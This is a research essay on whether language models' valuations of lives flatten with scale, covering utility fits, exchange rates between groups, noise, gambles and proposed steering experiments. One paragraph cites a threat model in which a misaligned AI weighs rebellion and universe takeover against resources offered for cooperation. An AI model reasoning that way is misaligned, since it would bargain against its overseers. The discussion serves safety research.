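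Flatter curves also make exchange rates more extreme. When two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^[(b₁ − b₂) / a], where b₁ and b₂ are the values of one unit of each outcome. If those values differ by 0.5, the rate is 1.6 for a slope of 1, but 12 for a slope of 0.2. A model that responds little to numbers can therefore seem strongly biased between groups when it has only a slight preference, because it takes many more people to outweigh that preference.

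The slope has no meaning on its own, because doubling all the values and all the noise would leave the predicted choices unchanged. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that choices between payoffs, environmental benefits and equality reveal the exchange rates between them, but not the overall scale of the preferences.

The best-known exchange rates come from Mazeika and colleagues, who reported in February 2025 that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Arctotherium (2025), an independent researcher, applied the method to newer models at the end of that year and reported that most still favoured some groups over others, for example by sexual orientation. Both sets of results depend on the logarithmic curve.

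### Value curves in newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the first step, without the logarithmic fit, on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted values predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Within each religion, species or country, the value almost always rose with the number of individuals saved (an average rank correlation of 0.9998), whereas the gifts in the donation experiment fell.

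A rank correlation measures only order, so it would be as high for a nearly flat curve as for a proportional one. Zhou and Ackerman's examples for Qwen3.6 Plus give more information about the curve's shape.

| Outcome | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| 60 humans saved | 2.71 |
| 1 human saved | 2.15 |
| 60 cockroaches saved | −1.94 |
| 2 cockroaches saved | −2.13 |
| 1 cockroach saved | −2.49 |

The step from one cockroach to two is almost twice as large as the step from two to 60. On a logarithmic curve, the second step would be about five times the first. But a logarithmic curve fitted to these three points has a mean squared error of only 0.014, so it would easily pass the test in *Utility Engineering*. A line through the values for 1 and 60 cockroaches would imply that one human is worth about a million billion cockroaches, though none of the model's choices comes anywhere near that number.

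In the animal set, the difference between saving 60 humans and saving one covers only about a ninth of the range between the model's best and worst outcomes. In the religion set, the same model's three best outcomes all save 1,000 people and its three worst all save one, so the number accounts for almost the whole range. The model's values for animal species differ far more than its values for religions, so differences between species take up most of the range in the animal set. The contrast between the two sets therefore does not show that the model gives more weight to numbers when a question mentions religion.

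### Value or noise

Even a perfect logarithmic fit would not prove that a model values lives logarithmically. Suppose one model values N lives in proportion to N, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 × N, and another values them logarithmically, with noise that has a constant standard deviation of 0.2. The Thurstonian formula gives almost the same choice probabilities for both.

| Choice | Proportional value, growing noise | Logarithmic value, constant noise |
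|---|---|---|
| 120 lives over 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 150 lives over 100 | 92% | 92% |
| 200 lives over 100 | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 lives over 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same ambiguity kept psychologists from distinguishing a logarithmic number scale from a linear one whose noise grows with the number. More data would not resolve it, because with a slightly different kind of noise, the two scales predict exactly the same choices. Raising e to the power of each option's noisy logarithmic value keeps the larger value larger, so every choice stays the same. The resulting values are proportional to the number of lives, with a random multiplicative error of about 20%.

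Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that consistent preferences determine a utility function only up to monotonic transformations (any stretching that preserves the order). Their Thurstonian model resolves this by assuming that the noise is normally distributed on the scale it fits. The logarithmic shape therefore depends partly on that assumption.

The problem is worse when models are very consistent. If a model always saves 10 people rather than 1, and 100 rather than 10, researchers can infer the order of these outcomes from its choices but not the distances between them. Zhou and Ackerman had each model give its most likely answer every time, which removes most of the random variation that the Thurstonian formula relies on. The fitted distances then depend heavily on which other outcomes fall in between. If researchers test 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives and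 the fitting program spaces them evenly, the result is a logarithmic curve, whatever the model's actual values.

### Gambles over lives

Gambles can distinguish the two accounts, because stretching a scale unevenly can change how the averages of two options compare. Suppose a model can save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving either 1 or 100. The gamble saves 50.5 people on average, so a model that values lives in proportion to their number takes it. A model that values lives by the logarithm of their number gives the certain option a score of ln 10, or 2.30. It gives the gamble the average of ln 1 and ln 100, which are 0 and 4.61, so the gamble also scores 2.30 and the model is indifferent between the two.

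Researchers could measure how the value a model places on saving lives grows with their number by offering it a choice between saving a certain number of lives and a gamble with equal chances of saving 1 or 100. They would raise the certain number until the model stops choosing the gamble. The model should switch at 10 lives if value grows with the logarithm of the number saved, at about 30 if it grows with the square root, and at about 50 if it is proportional. The gamble's lower outcome has to be at least one life because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a model that followed a logarithmic curve exactly would refuse any gamble that might save nobody.

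Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value a gamble at the average of the values of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires, and found that larger models came closer to doing so. The gambles they describe involve sums of money, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and uncertain events, such as the 2028 US presidential election. They report no result for gambles over numbers of lives. If the same pattern held there, it would be good evidence that the fitted curve describes value rather than noise.

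Other researchers have used such gambles to study framing. In one example from *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a model chooses between two programmes for 300 people with a deadly disease. The first has a certain outcome, which one wording describes as saving 100 people and another as 200 people dying. The second is a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 300, which gives the same result on average.

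A model that values every life equally should be indifferent between the certain option and the gamble in both wordings. A square-root curve for lives saved gives the certain option 10 points and the gamble 5.8. If the model applies the same curve to deaths, the certain option scores −14.1 and the gamble −11.5, so it prefers the gamble. A change of choice between the two wordings would therefore be a sign that the model applies a flattening curve to whichever number the question mentions. But because both options save the same number of lives on average, even slight flattening can decide the answer, so this question does not measure how strong the flattening is.

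Testing models with gambles would not rule out every effect of noisy number perception. A model might reject a gamble that could save 100 lives because the noise makes large prizes seem smaller, as in Khaw and colleagues' account of human risk aversion. Researchers would have to check whether the model also misjudges the average number of lives saved.

### Does the question measure a trade?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* raised a more basic objection in an online discussion with its first author. The question in the prompt is which state of the world the model would prefer, not which group it would save. A model might treat this as a question about which news it would rather hear. For example, news that doctors have cured someone of malaria in a country with almost no malaria also reveals that someone caught it there.

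A critic who ran the released code found that GPT-4o mini sometimes preferred $30 to saving a person from terminal illness. Its stated reason was that the money would benefit it directly, and it showed no sign of understanding that the person would die. When the critic reworded both options to state what would happen to the money and the person in each case, the model chose the life more than 99.9% of the time. With similar rewording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

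The first author could not reproduce the $30 answer; the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, the model's odds changed from run to run. The first author pointed out that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so one can infer little else about a country from news of a cure. The author had found that adding that the patients "would otherwise die" gave similar results, and this wording made it clear that the model was choosing between two groups. The critic replied that the published results seemed to come from the version without those words.

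The $30 answer is too unstable to be strong evidence, but the effect of rewording on the exchange rates is a serious problem. If GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as highly as ten American lives, stating explicitly that the other group would die should not change its answers much. The first author responded that the two wordings describe different states of the world and accepted that the model has no single set of values for all situations. On that view, an exchange rate describes the model's answers to one kind of question.

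#### Indifference and the order of the options

Critics also noticed that models often chose whichever option came first. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Counting the inconsistent answers as 50–50 also helped the Thurstonian model predict other choices.

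That is a good answer to the objection that the answers are meaningless, but it means that the fitted noise partly measures a range of indifference, which in this example could span several thousand dollars. A Thurstonian model replaces that range with a smooth curve. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which tested models on trade-offs specific to AI, found that coherent trade-offs were rare and that some models switched their answers at a threshold. Averaging over such switches can produce a smooth value curve that doesn't describe any single answer.

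Giving models a neutral option changes the results even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on the scale without a neutral midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on the scale that had one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models asked about their preferences gave neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time when neutral options were available.

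GPT-4o could still have a preference despite its neutral answers, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable response. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides. But a preference that only breaks ties would give an exchange rate close to one. To confirm a rate of ten to one, researchers would have to show that the model chooses to save one Japanese person over five Americans when the question is worded plainly and the options appear in either order.

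#### From stated preferences to actions

Another critic argued that the claim about trading ten American lives for one Japanese life needs evidence from a realistic task. The critic suggested testing what military advice a model gives, how it compares charities, or how many workplace deaths it tolerates while running a simulated company. The first author replied that stated values are worth studying even before a model acts on them, since people would worry about someone who said they hated a certain nationality.

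Besides giving models choices between "A" and "B", Mazeika and colleagues asked them open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that models answer consistently across formats, but in both formats the model only reports what it would prefer.

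Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they value more. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese, in competitions whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges preferred the work done for a high-value outcome in 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the work. When the prompt told the model to try harder, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

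A fitted value curve is therefore a poor predictor of how much effort a model makes. It could still predict how a model allocates medicine or money when asked, which this experiment did not test. The lack of an effect on effort is not evidence of scope insensitivity, because a good assistant should arguably translate a text equally well whether the reward is one life saved or 1,000.

Reasoning may also change the exchange rates. *Utility Engineering*'s first author said in the discussion that the rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. The GPT-4o rates come from answers given without reasoning, but a recent model advising on a real decision would probably reason first.

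### Small groups in traffic dilemmas

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people from 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' ages, whether they were people or pets, and which group was larger.

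For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability of sparing a group, averaged over all the other factors. If a model spares a group 75% of the time when it is the larger one and 25% when it is the smaller one, the effect of group size is 50 percentage points. Takemoto then combined all nine effects to measure each model's distance from human preferences. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%, and reasoning models were closer still.

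These results are weak evidence of how a model values each additional person. A model could become more humanlike by changing how it treats pets or pedestrians, without changing how it responds to numbers. The size effect also combines all differences in group size, so one extra person counts the same as several. People often respond too little to large numbers, so resembling them is a doubtful goal here.

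Small groups could still be a useful test if researchers reported each pair of numbers separately. If value is proportional to the number of people saved, going from four people to five adds as much value as going from one to two. On a logarithmic curve, going from four to five adds only about a third as much (0.22 compared with 0.69). A model with a logarithmic curve should therefore be more willing to make the car swerve to save two people instead of one than to save five instead of four. Noise that grows with the number of people could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to test choices between gambles to tell the two explanations apart.

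### When a flattening curve is a mistake

Suppose a model values each rescue at ln N, where N is the number of people saved. Ten separate rescues of 10 people are worth 2.30 each, or 23.0 in total, while a single rescue of the same 100 people is worth 4.6. The model therefore values the same survivors five times as much when they are rescued in separate groups. Language models are especially vulnerable to this problem because they answer questions in many separate conversations, without information about how many people their other answers affect.

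Applying a flattening curve to the total number of lives saved everywhere would remove the effect of grouping, but the curve would then be almost straight within any one decision. If other efforts have already saved a million people, saving 100 more adds almost exactly ten times as much logarithmic value as saving 10 more. A curve over the worldwide total therefore doesn't justify a model valuing 100 lives in a single decision at only twice as much as 10.

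The additive view, on which each life adds the same value, rests on the idea that dying is just as great a loss to a person whether or not others die too. The interests of the people at risk also support it. Suppose 100,000 people are in danger. One programme will save 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and another has a 5% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 1% chance of survival under the first programme and 5% under the second, so everyone has reason to prefer the second. Under a square-root curve, however, the first programme scores 32 and the second 16.

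The most natural reply is to appeal to risk aversion. The second programme has a 95% chance of saving nobody, and a health minister who makes such a decision only once cannot count on good and bad luck evening out. The minister might reasonably care more about avoiding the worst result than about raising the average. This does not require each additional life to be worth less, because the minister could value all lives equally and still give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

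Risk aversion also does not support a flattening curve for deaths. If the badness of a disaster grows with the logarithm of the number killed, 10 certain deaths are as bad as an even chance of 1 or 100 deaths. A decision-maker with this curve would seek risk, accepting a serious chance of mass death to avoid a small, certain loss.

On a third view, value has an upper limit. Without one, tiny chances of enormous benefits can dominate every other concern. A one-in-a-million chance of saving two billion people saves 2,000 on average, so the additive view ranks it above saving 1,000 people for certain. Many people find that ranking hard to accept, and a limit on value can reverse it. But the limit can be very high. If the value of saving N people is N / (N + 100 million), the certain rescue ranks higher, and saving 100 people is still worth almost exactly ten times as much as saving 10. An upper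 limit can therefore justify a value curve that flattens at hundreds of millions of lives, but not one that flattens from the first few.

Diminishing value is much less controversial for money than for lives. Extra money goes to a person whose most urgent needs are already met, whereas each additional life saved is that of a different person, who needs it as much as the first person did.

A flattening curve for money or resources may even be desirable in an AI system. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a misaligned AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion. If it valued resources in proportion to the square root of their amount, more than a quarter would be enough.

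## Whether compressed number representations cause scope insensitivity

A model that stores numbers on a logarithmic scale does not have to value lives logarithmically, because the value also depends on the readout. Suppose a model stores N lives at the position x = log₁₀ N, so 100 lives are at 2 and 10,000 lives are at 4. It can either save 100 people for certain or take a gamble that saves 10,000 people or nobody. The table shows the values that three different readouts produce from these two positions.

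| Readout | Value of 100 lives | Value of 10,000 lives | Chance at which the options are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + x | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Partly exponential, 10^(x/2) | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Exponential, 10^x | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The linear readout preserves the compression in the choice, while the exponential readout removes it completely. Noise on the scale makes little difference. If positions are typically off by 0.1, the exponential readout gives values between about 79 and 126 for 100, and between about 7,900 and 12,600 for 10,000, so the second value is still about 100 times the first. Noise flattens the curve only if the model also shifts its estimates towards typical numbers, as in Khaw and colleagues' account of how people choose between sums of money.

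A model could treat every life equally without an exponential readout. It can multiply the chance of success by the number of people saved by adding their logarithms. In base 10, a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people scores −2 + 4 = 2, the same as saving 100 people for certain. This fails for a gamble with two good outcomes, such as saving either 1 person or 100, because the model then has to average the numbers themselves rather than their logarithms. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the logarithmic scale by using the digits to multiply 0.01 by 10,000.

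An uncompressed scale does not guarantee scope sensitivity either, since a readout can take the logarithm of a linear code. Whether compression causes scope insensitivity therefore depends on what particular models do.

### Five possible causes

A flat value curve for lives could have at least five causes. Compression in the model's number representations may carry over into its valuations. The model may have learned its valuations from how people write about deaths. Instruction tuning may have taught it a habit, such as giving generously to any appeal. The answer scale may leave no room for larger values. Or the model may consistently apply a principle under which each extra life adds less value.

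Comparing lives with a neutral object would help to separate these causes. Suppose a builder can sell every brick at the same price and wants the highest average income. Nothing in ethics or in writing about disasters would make 10,000 bricks worth less than 100 times as much as 100 bricks. If a model still gave less value to each additional brick as the number grew, that would suggest a more general cause.

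| Cause | Bricks | Lives, options side by side | Lives, base model | Lives, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed number scale | Flatten like lives | Flatten | Flatten | Flatten less if the model calculates |
| Copied from writing about deaths | Proportional | May flatten less, as in people | Flatten or fall | May still flatten |
| Habit from instruction tuning | Proportional, unless the habit is general | Depends on the habit | No flattening | May still flatten |
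| Limited answer scale | Flatten near the limit | Flatten less if the model spreads out its answers | Flatten near the limit | Flatten near the limit |
| Principle that extra lives add less | Proportional | Same curve | Depends on where the model learned it | Same curve |

Another test is to write the same number in two ways. "3 million people" and "3,000,000 people" should have the same value under any moral principle. If the first phrase were lower on the scale in a model's hidden states, and the scale determined the model's choices, the model should also give up less to save "3 million people" than to save "3,000,000 people".

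For small numbers, it may hardly matter whether the number is written in digits or words. Wu and colleagues show two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond almost identically to numbers in digits, such as "17", and in words, such as "seventeen" (correlation 0.96). But these are two chosen examples, and neither involves a word like "million". Cacioli planned to test number words but did not run the test.

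### The same amounts with different values

The best evidence against a fixed link between encoding and value comes from ratings of money. Marks and Vollberg found that two models' ratings of wins and losses became almost proportional to the amounts when the amounts appeared in one list. The same thing happened when the amounts were percentage changes in a share price. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for separate ratings, 0.52 to 0.68 when the models could see their earlier ratings, and 0.98 to 0.99 for a list.

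The curve also straightened when the models gave one rating at a time with the earlier ones in view. The comparison itself therefore seems to matter, and not only the list format, which could encourage a model to spread out its ratings. If a model's encoding of an amount fixed the value it assigns, the ratings should have stayed flat. The encoding could still fix the value if a list changes how the model encodes each amount, which is possible because hidden states depend on context. Marks and Vollberg did not examine hidden states.

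Across nine chat models, the exponents for separate ratings of wins and losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini's were at most 0.03, close to the 0.01 that Cacioli found for hidden states, but the two kinds of exponent mean different things. An exponent of 0.01 indicates logarithmic spacing in hidden states, while in ratings it means that a model rates a win of £12 only about 4% higher than a win of £0.20. A linear readout of a logarithmic scale can be steep or nearly flat depending on its weights, so the encoding does not predict how steeply ratings rise with the amount.

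Gemini 3 Flash's ratings suggest that the answer scale causes some of the flattening. On a scale from −50 to 50, it rated wins of up to £2 at about 38 on average, and wins of £6 or more at about 50, the maximum. It rated losses of the same sizes at about −10 and −26. Larger amounts therefore counted about 1.3 times as much as smaller ones for wins, and 2.7 times as much for losses. The curve was flatter for wins, where the ratings reached the top of the scale.

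### Before and after instruction tuning

Flat ratings of money can occur without instruction tuning. In the one base model that Marks and Vollberg tested, Llama-3.1-405B, the exponent was about 0.07, which makes a win of £12 worth only about a third more than a win of £0.20. They call the result preliminary because it came from an earlier version of the prompt and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. The model's average rating for a win of £5 was already about 41 out of 50, so the limit of the scale could have helped lower the exponent here too.

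The comparison of charitable giving by base and tuned models concerns whether victims are identified, not how many there are. In Raiyan's first experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B gave $3.11 to a named child and $2.25 in response to statistics. The tuned version gave $5.00 to the child and $4.01 in response to statistics.

Raiyan concludes that tuning amplifies the bias towards a named child, because the standardised effect, which is the gap between the gifts divided by their spread, rose from 0.47 to 1.38. Most of that increase came from the tuned model's answers varying less, as the gap itself only grew from 86 to 99 cents. Tuning raised the gifts overall by more than it widened the gap. The gift to the named child reached the $5 limit, which may have hidden a wider gap.

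### How people write about deaths

In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 texts that mention deaths, taken from the New York Times, a large collection of online news, and Reddit's forums on politics and world news. They scored the tone of each text by averaging people's ratings of its words, leaving out the numbers and the phrases about death.

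In both news collections, articles that mentioned 10 to 99 deaths had the most negative tone. Among articles that mentioned any deaths, those that mentioned 1,000 or more had the least negative tone. Reddit comments did not show this pattern, although in all three collections the language was less intense for 1,000 or more deaths than for 1 to 99.

A model that copied its concern from the tone of news would therefore show the most concern for tens of deaths and less for thousands. Neither a compressed number scale nor a principle that each extra life adds less than the one before predicts this peak. In Raiyan's victim-count experiment, a model that copied the news would give more as the count rose from one child to the middle of the range, then less. The reported overall decline from one child to three million doesn't show whether gifts peaked in between.

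However, tone is only a loose guide to value. An article that mentions thousands of deaths may be about history or policy, and its score reflects the whole article, not only the deaths. When a prompt asks for a donation, a model may imitate charity appeals more than news.

A model's responses could flatten more for lives than for bricks because of how it encodes numbers of deaths. Among the same texts, 48% of those from the New York Times mentioned 1 to 9 deaths, 32% mentioned 10 to 99, 16% mentioned 100 to 999, and 4% mentioned more. If a model had a separate scale for deaths and gave each range as much room as its share of the text, as efficient coding suggests, it would compress deaths more than a logarithmic scale does.

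On Reddit, 39% of the texts mentioned at least 1,000 deaths, partly because users exaggerate about millions dying. The shape of a model's scale for deaths would therefore depend on the mix of text it was trained on. Researchers would have to measure the scales for deaths and bricks separately before attributing a difference to moral attitudes.

### A model with both kinds of evidence

Llama 3 8B Instruct is one of the few models with evidence on both number encoding and charitable giving. Cacioli found that the distances between its hidden states for numbers from 1 to 1,000 were close to logarithmic. In Raiyan's first experiment, the model gave $5 on every trial, whether the appeal named one child or described millions of people.

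We can't infer its value curve from those gifts, because a model that valued lives proportionally would also give the $5 limit every time if one child were enough to make it give that much. In Raiyan's experiment on cultural distance, tuned Llama 3 models also gave $5 wherever the victims lived. Raiyan does not report this model's victim-count results separately. If it gave $5 at every count, the limit would have kept its gifts flat, and it would have contributed nothing to the average decline.

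The base version has almost the same number geometry. The logarithmic formula explained 88% of the variation in its distances, compared with 86% in the tuned version. Its gifts were quite different from the tuned version's, averaging $1.40 for a named child and $3.00 in response to statistics. But it often failed to follow the answer format, which left few usable trials, and the named child drew the larger gift when the model always chose its most likely words. Models with similar number scales can therefore give very different answers, but these two differed mainly because the tuned version's gifts were at the limit and the base version often failed to follow the instructions.

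Comparisons between other models have a similar weakness. All four models that Cacioli tested represented numbers logarithmically, but in the donation experiments the number of children affected some models' donations much more than others'. An encoding that hardly differs between models cannot by itself explain why their responses differ so much. It could still contribute to the average response. Nobody has measured the number scales of most of the models in the donation experiments.

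### Studies that come close

A limited search found no study that measures number encoding and moral valuation in the same model, or that changes a model's representation of a number while the model makes a moral choice.

Among studies of how models represent value, the one by Mazeika and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Their probes predicted the value of an outcome better from later layers than from earlier ones. They did not probe for numbers, but researchers could fit a second probe to the same hidden states to predict N in outcomes such as "N people saved". Comparing the two probes would show whether the represented value follows N's position on the model's number scale.

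Mazeika and colleagues also developed a method for changing a model's values to match those of a simulated citizen assembly, which reduced the model's political bias. A similar method could be used to make a model value lives in proportion to their number. If the model's number scale stayed as compressed as before, this would show that a compressed scale does not force the valuation to flatten.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied how a model picks a number between 1 and 30 when any number is a valid answer. It steered the model's hidden states and swapped them between prompts, but involved no moral choice. Models can favour some numbers even when nothing depends on the choice, so a $3 gift in a donation experiment may partly reflect a tendency to write "3". Steering a magnitude direction while a model writes an amount could also change the amount directly, without changing how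 much the model values lives.

### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would ask for a choice between two options, labelled A and B. The first saves N people for certain, and the second has a chance p of saving M people but otherwise saves nobody. The prompt would state that all of them will otherwise die. The researchers would vary p to find the break-even chance p*, at which the model picks each option equally often. The exponent of the value curve is then

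a = log p* / log (N/M)

If a model is indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and a 1% chance of saving 10,000, the exponent is 1, which means the model values lives in proportion to their number. If the chance has to be 10% before the model is indifferent, the exponent is 0.5. Half of the questions would present the gamble first, and a matching set would ask about a builder's bricks instead of lives.

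The tuned and base versions of Llama 3 8B would be good models to start with, because researchers already know the geometry of their number representations. The first tests could use numbers below 1,000, such as 7 and 713, most of which the model probably reads as single tokens. Later tests could extend to millions, in both digits and words. The tests should also include a larger open model, since the choices of an 8-billion-parameter model may be too inconsistent to show a clear curve.

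#### Measuring the scale in the same prompts

Before changing anything, the researchers would record the hidden states for the numbers in these same questions about lives and bricks, because a scale measured in a sentence like "The number 40 is a quantity" may not apply to 40 deaths. They would train a probe on some of the numbers and test it on others, then measure how the scale spaces the numbers for lives and for bricks.

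Researchers would also ask the model which programme could save more people, and by what factor. If it got these answers wrong, a flat value curve could simply mean that it had misread the question.

#### Moving one number along the scale

The intervention would move the hidden state for M along the magnitude direction and leave the digits in the prompt unchanged. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used a suitable formula to shift a model from one language to another:

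h′ = h + α × Δ × d

Here h is the hidden state, d is the unit-length direction, and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d. For numbers, Δ would be the distance that corresponds to a tenfold increase, and α would be the number of such steps. The researchers should use a direction that affects which number the model treats as larger, like the one Hindupur and colleagues found, not just the direction that best predicts a number.

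Suppose the researchers move the model's representation of 10,000 to where it would normally represent 100,000. The table shows the break-even chances expected under each cause when the certain option is 100 lives or bricks.

| Cause | Lives, before | Lives, after | Bricks, before | Bricks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed number scale, linear readout | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Copied from writing about deaths | Well above 1% | Little change, or higher | 1% | 0.1% |
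| Habit from instruction tuning | Above 1% in the tuned model only | Depends on the habit | 1% | 0.1% |
| Limited answer scale | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Principle that extra lives add less (square root) | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

A limited answer scale should flatten the model's curve for ratings and gifts but not for choices, because in a choice the model only picks A or B.

The results for bricks are needed to distinguish a compressed number scale from a logarithmic principle that the model might apply only to lives. Changing the number would affect the model's choices about lives in the same way under either explanation, but only a cause that affects numbers in general would produce the same flattening for bricks.

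Ordinary risk aversion would also raise the break-even chance, but the intervention would then have a different effect. If a model valued lives proportionally but always required twice the fair chance, the intervention would lower its break-even chance tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%. With a linear readout of a logarithmic scale, the break-even chance would fall by only a sixth.

#### Controls

The researchers should also shift the hidden state by the same distance in random directions, as in Cacioli's patching experiment. These shifts should have little effect on the break-even chance.

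A second formula from *Steering the Language Axis* removes a direction's influence:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] × d

If μ is the average hidden state, this puts every number at the same position along d. A model that relied only on that direction would treat 1,000 and 100,000 lives alike. If the tested model's choices did not change, it would have to be getting the number from elsewhere, such as the digits.

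If the intervention does not change the moral choice, it may not have worked at all. To check, the researchers should apply the same shift when the model is only asked which programme could save more people. If the shift changes those answers but not the moral choices, the model probably uses other information to value lives. If it changes neither, the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or layer.

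Researchers should also repeat the experiment with written reasoning. A model that writes "1% of 10,000 is 100" has copied the digits from the prompt, so moving the hidden state should affect its answer less. If the value it assigns to lives still flattens as the number grows, while the value it assigns to bricks becomes proportional to the number, the compressed number scale is unlikely to be the cause of the flattening for lives.

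#### Changing the training text

Even if moving a number along the model's internal scale gave a clear result, it would not explain why the model has a linear readout. The model might have learned from human writing that each tenfold increase in deaths matters about equally, and a linear readout of a logarithmic scale is an easy way to reproduce that. If so, training the same model with a different number scale would produce a different readout but the same valuation.

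Researchers could test this by training two models on text that differs only in how common large numbers are, with every passage about deaths kept the same. If efficient coding is right, the model that sees more large numbers should have a less compressed scale. Its valuation of lives should flatten less than the other model's if the scale is the cause, but should be the same if the models copied their valuations from the passages about deaths. Training would be the most expensive part of the experiment, because the models would have to be large enough to make consistent choices about lives.
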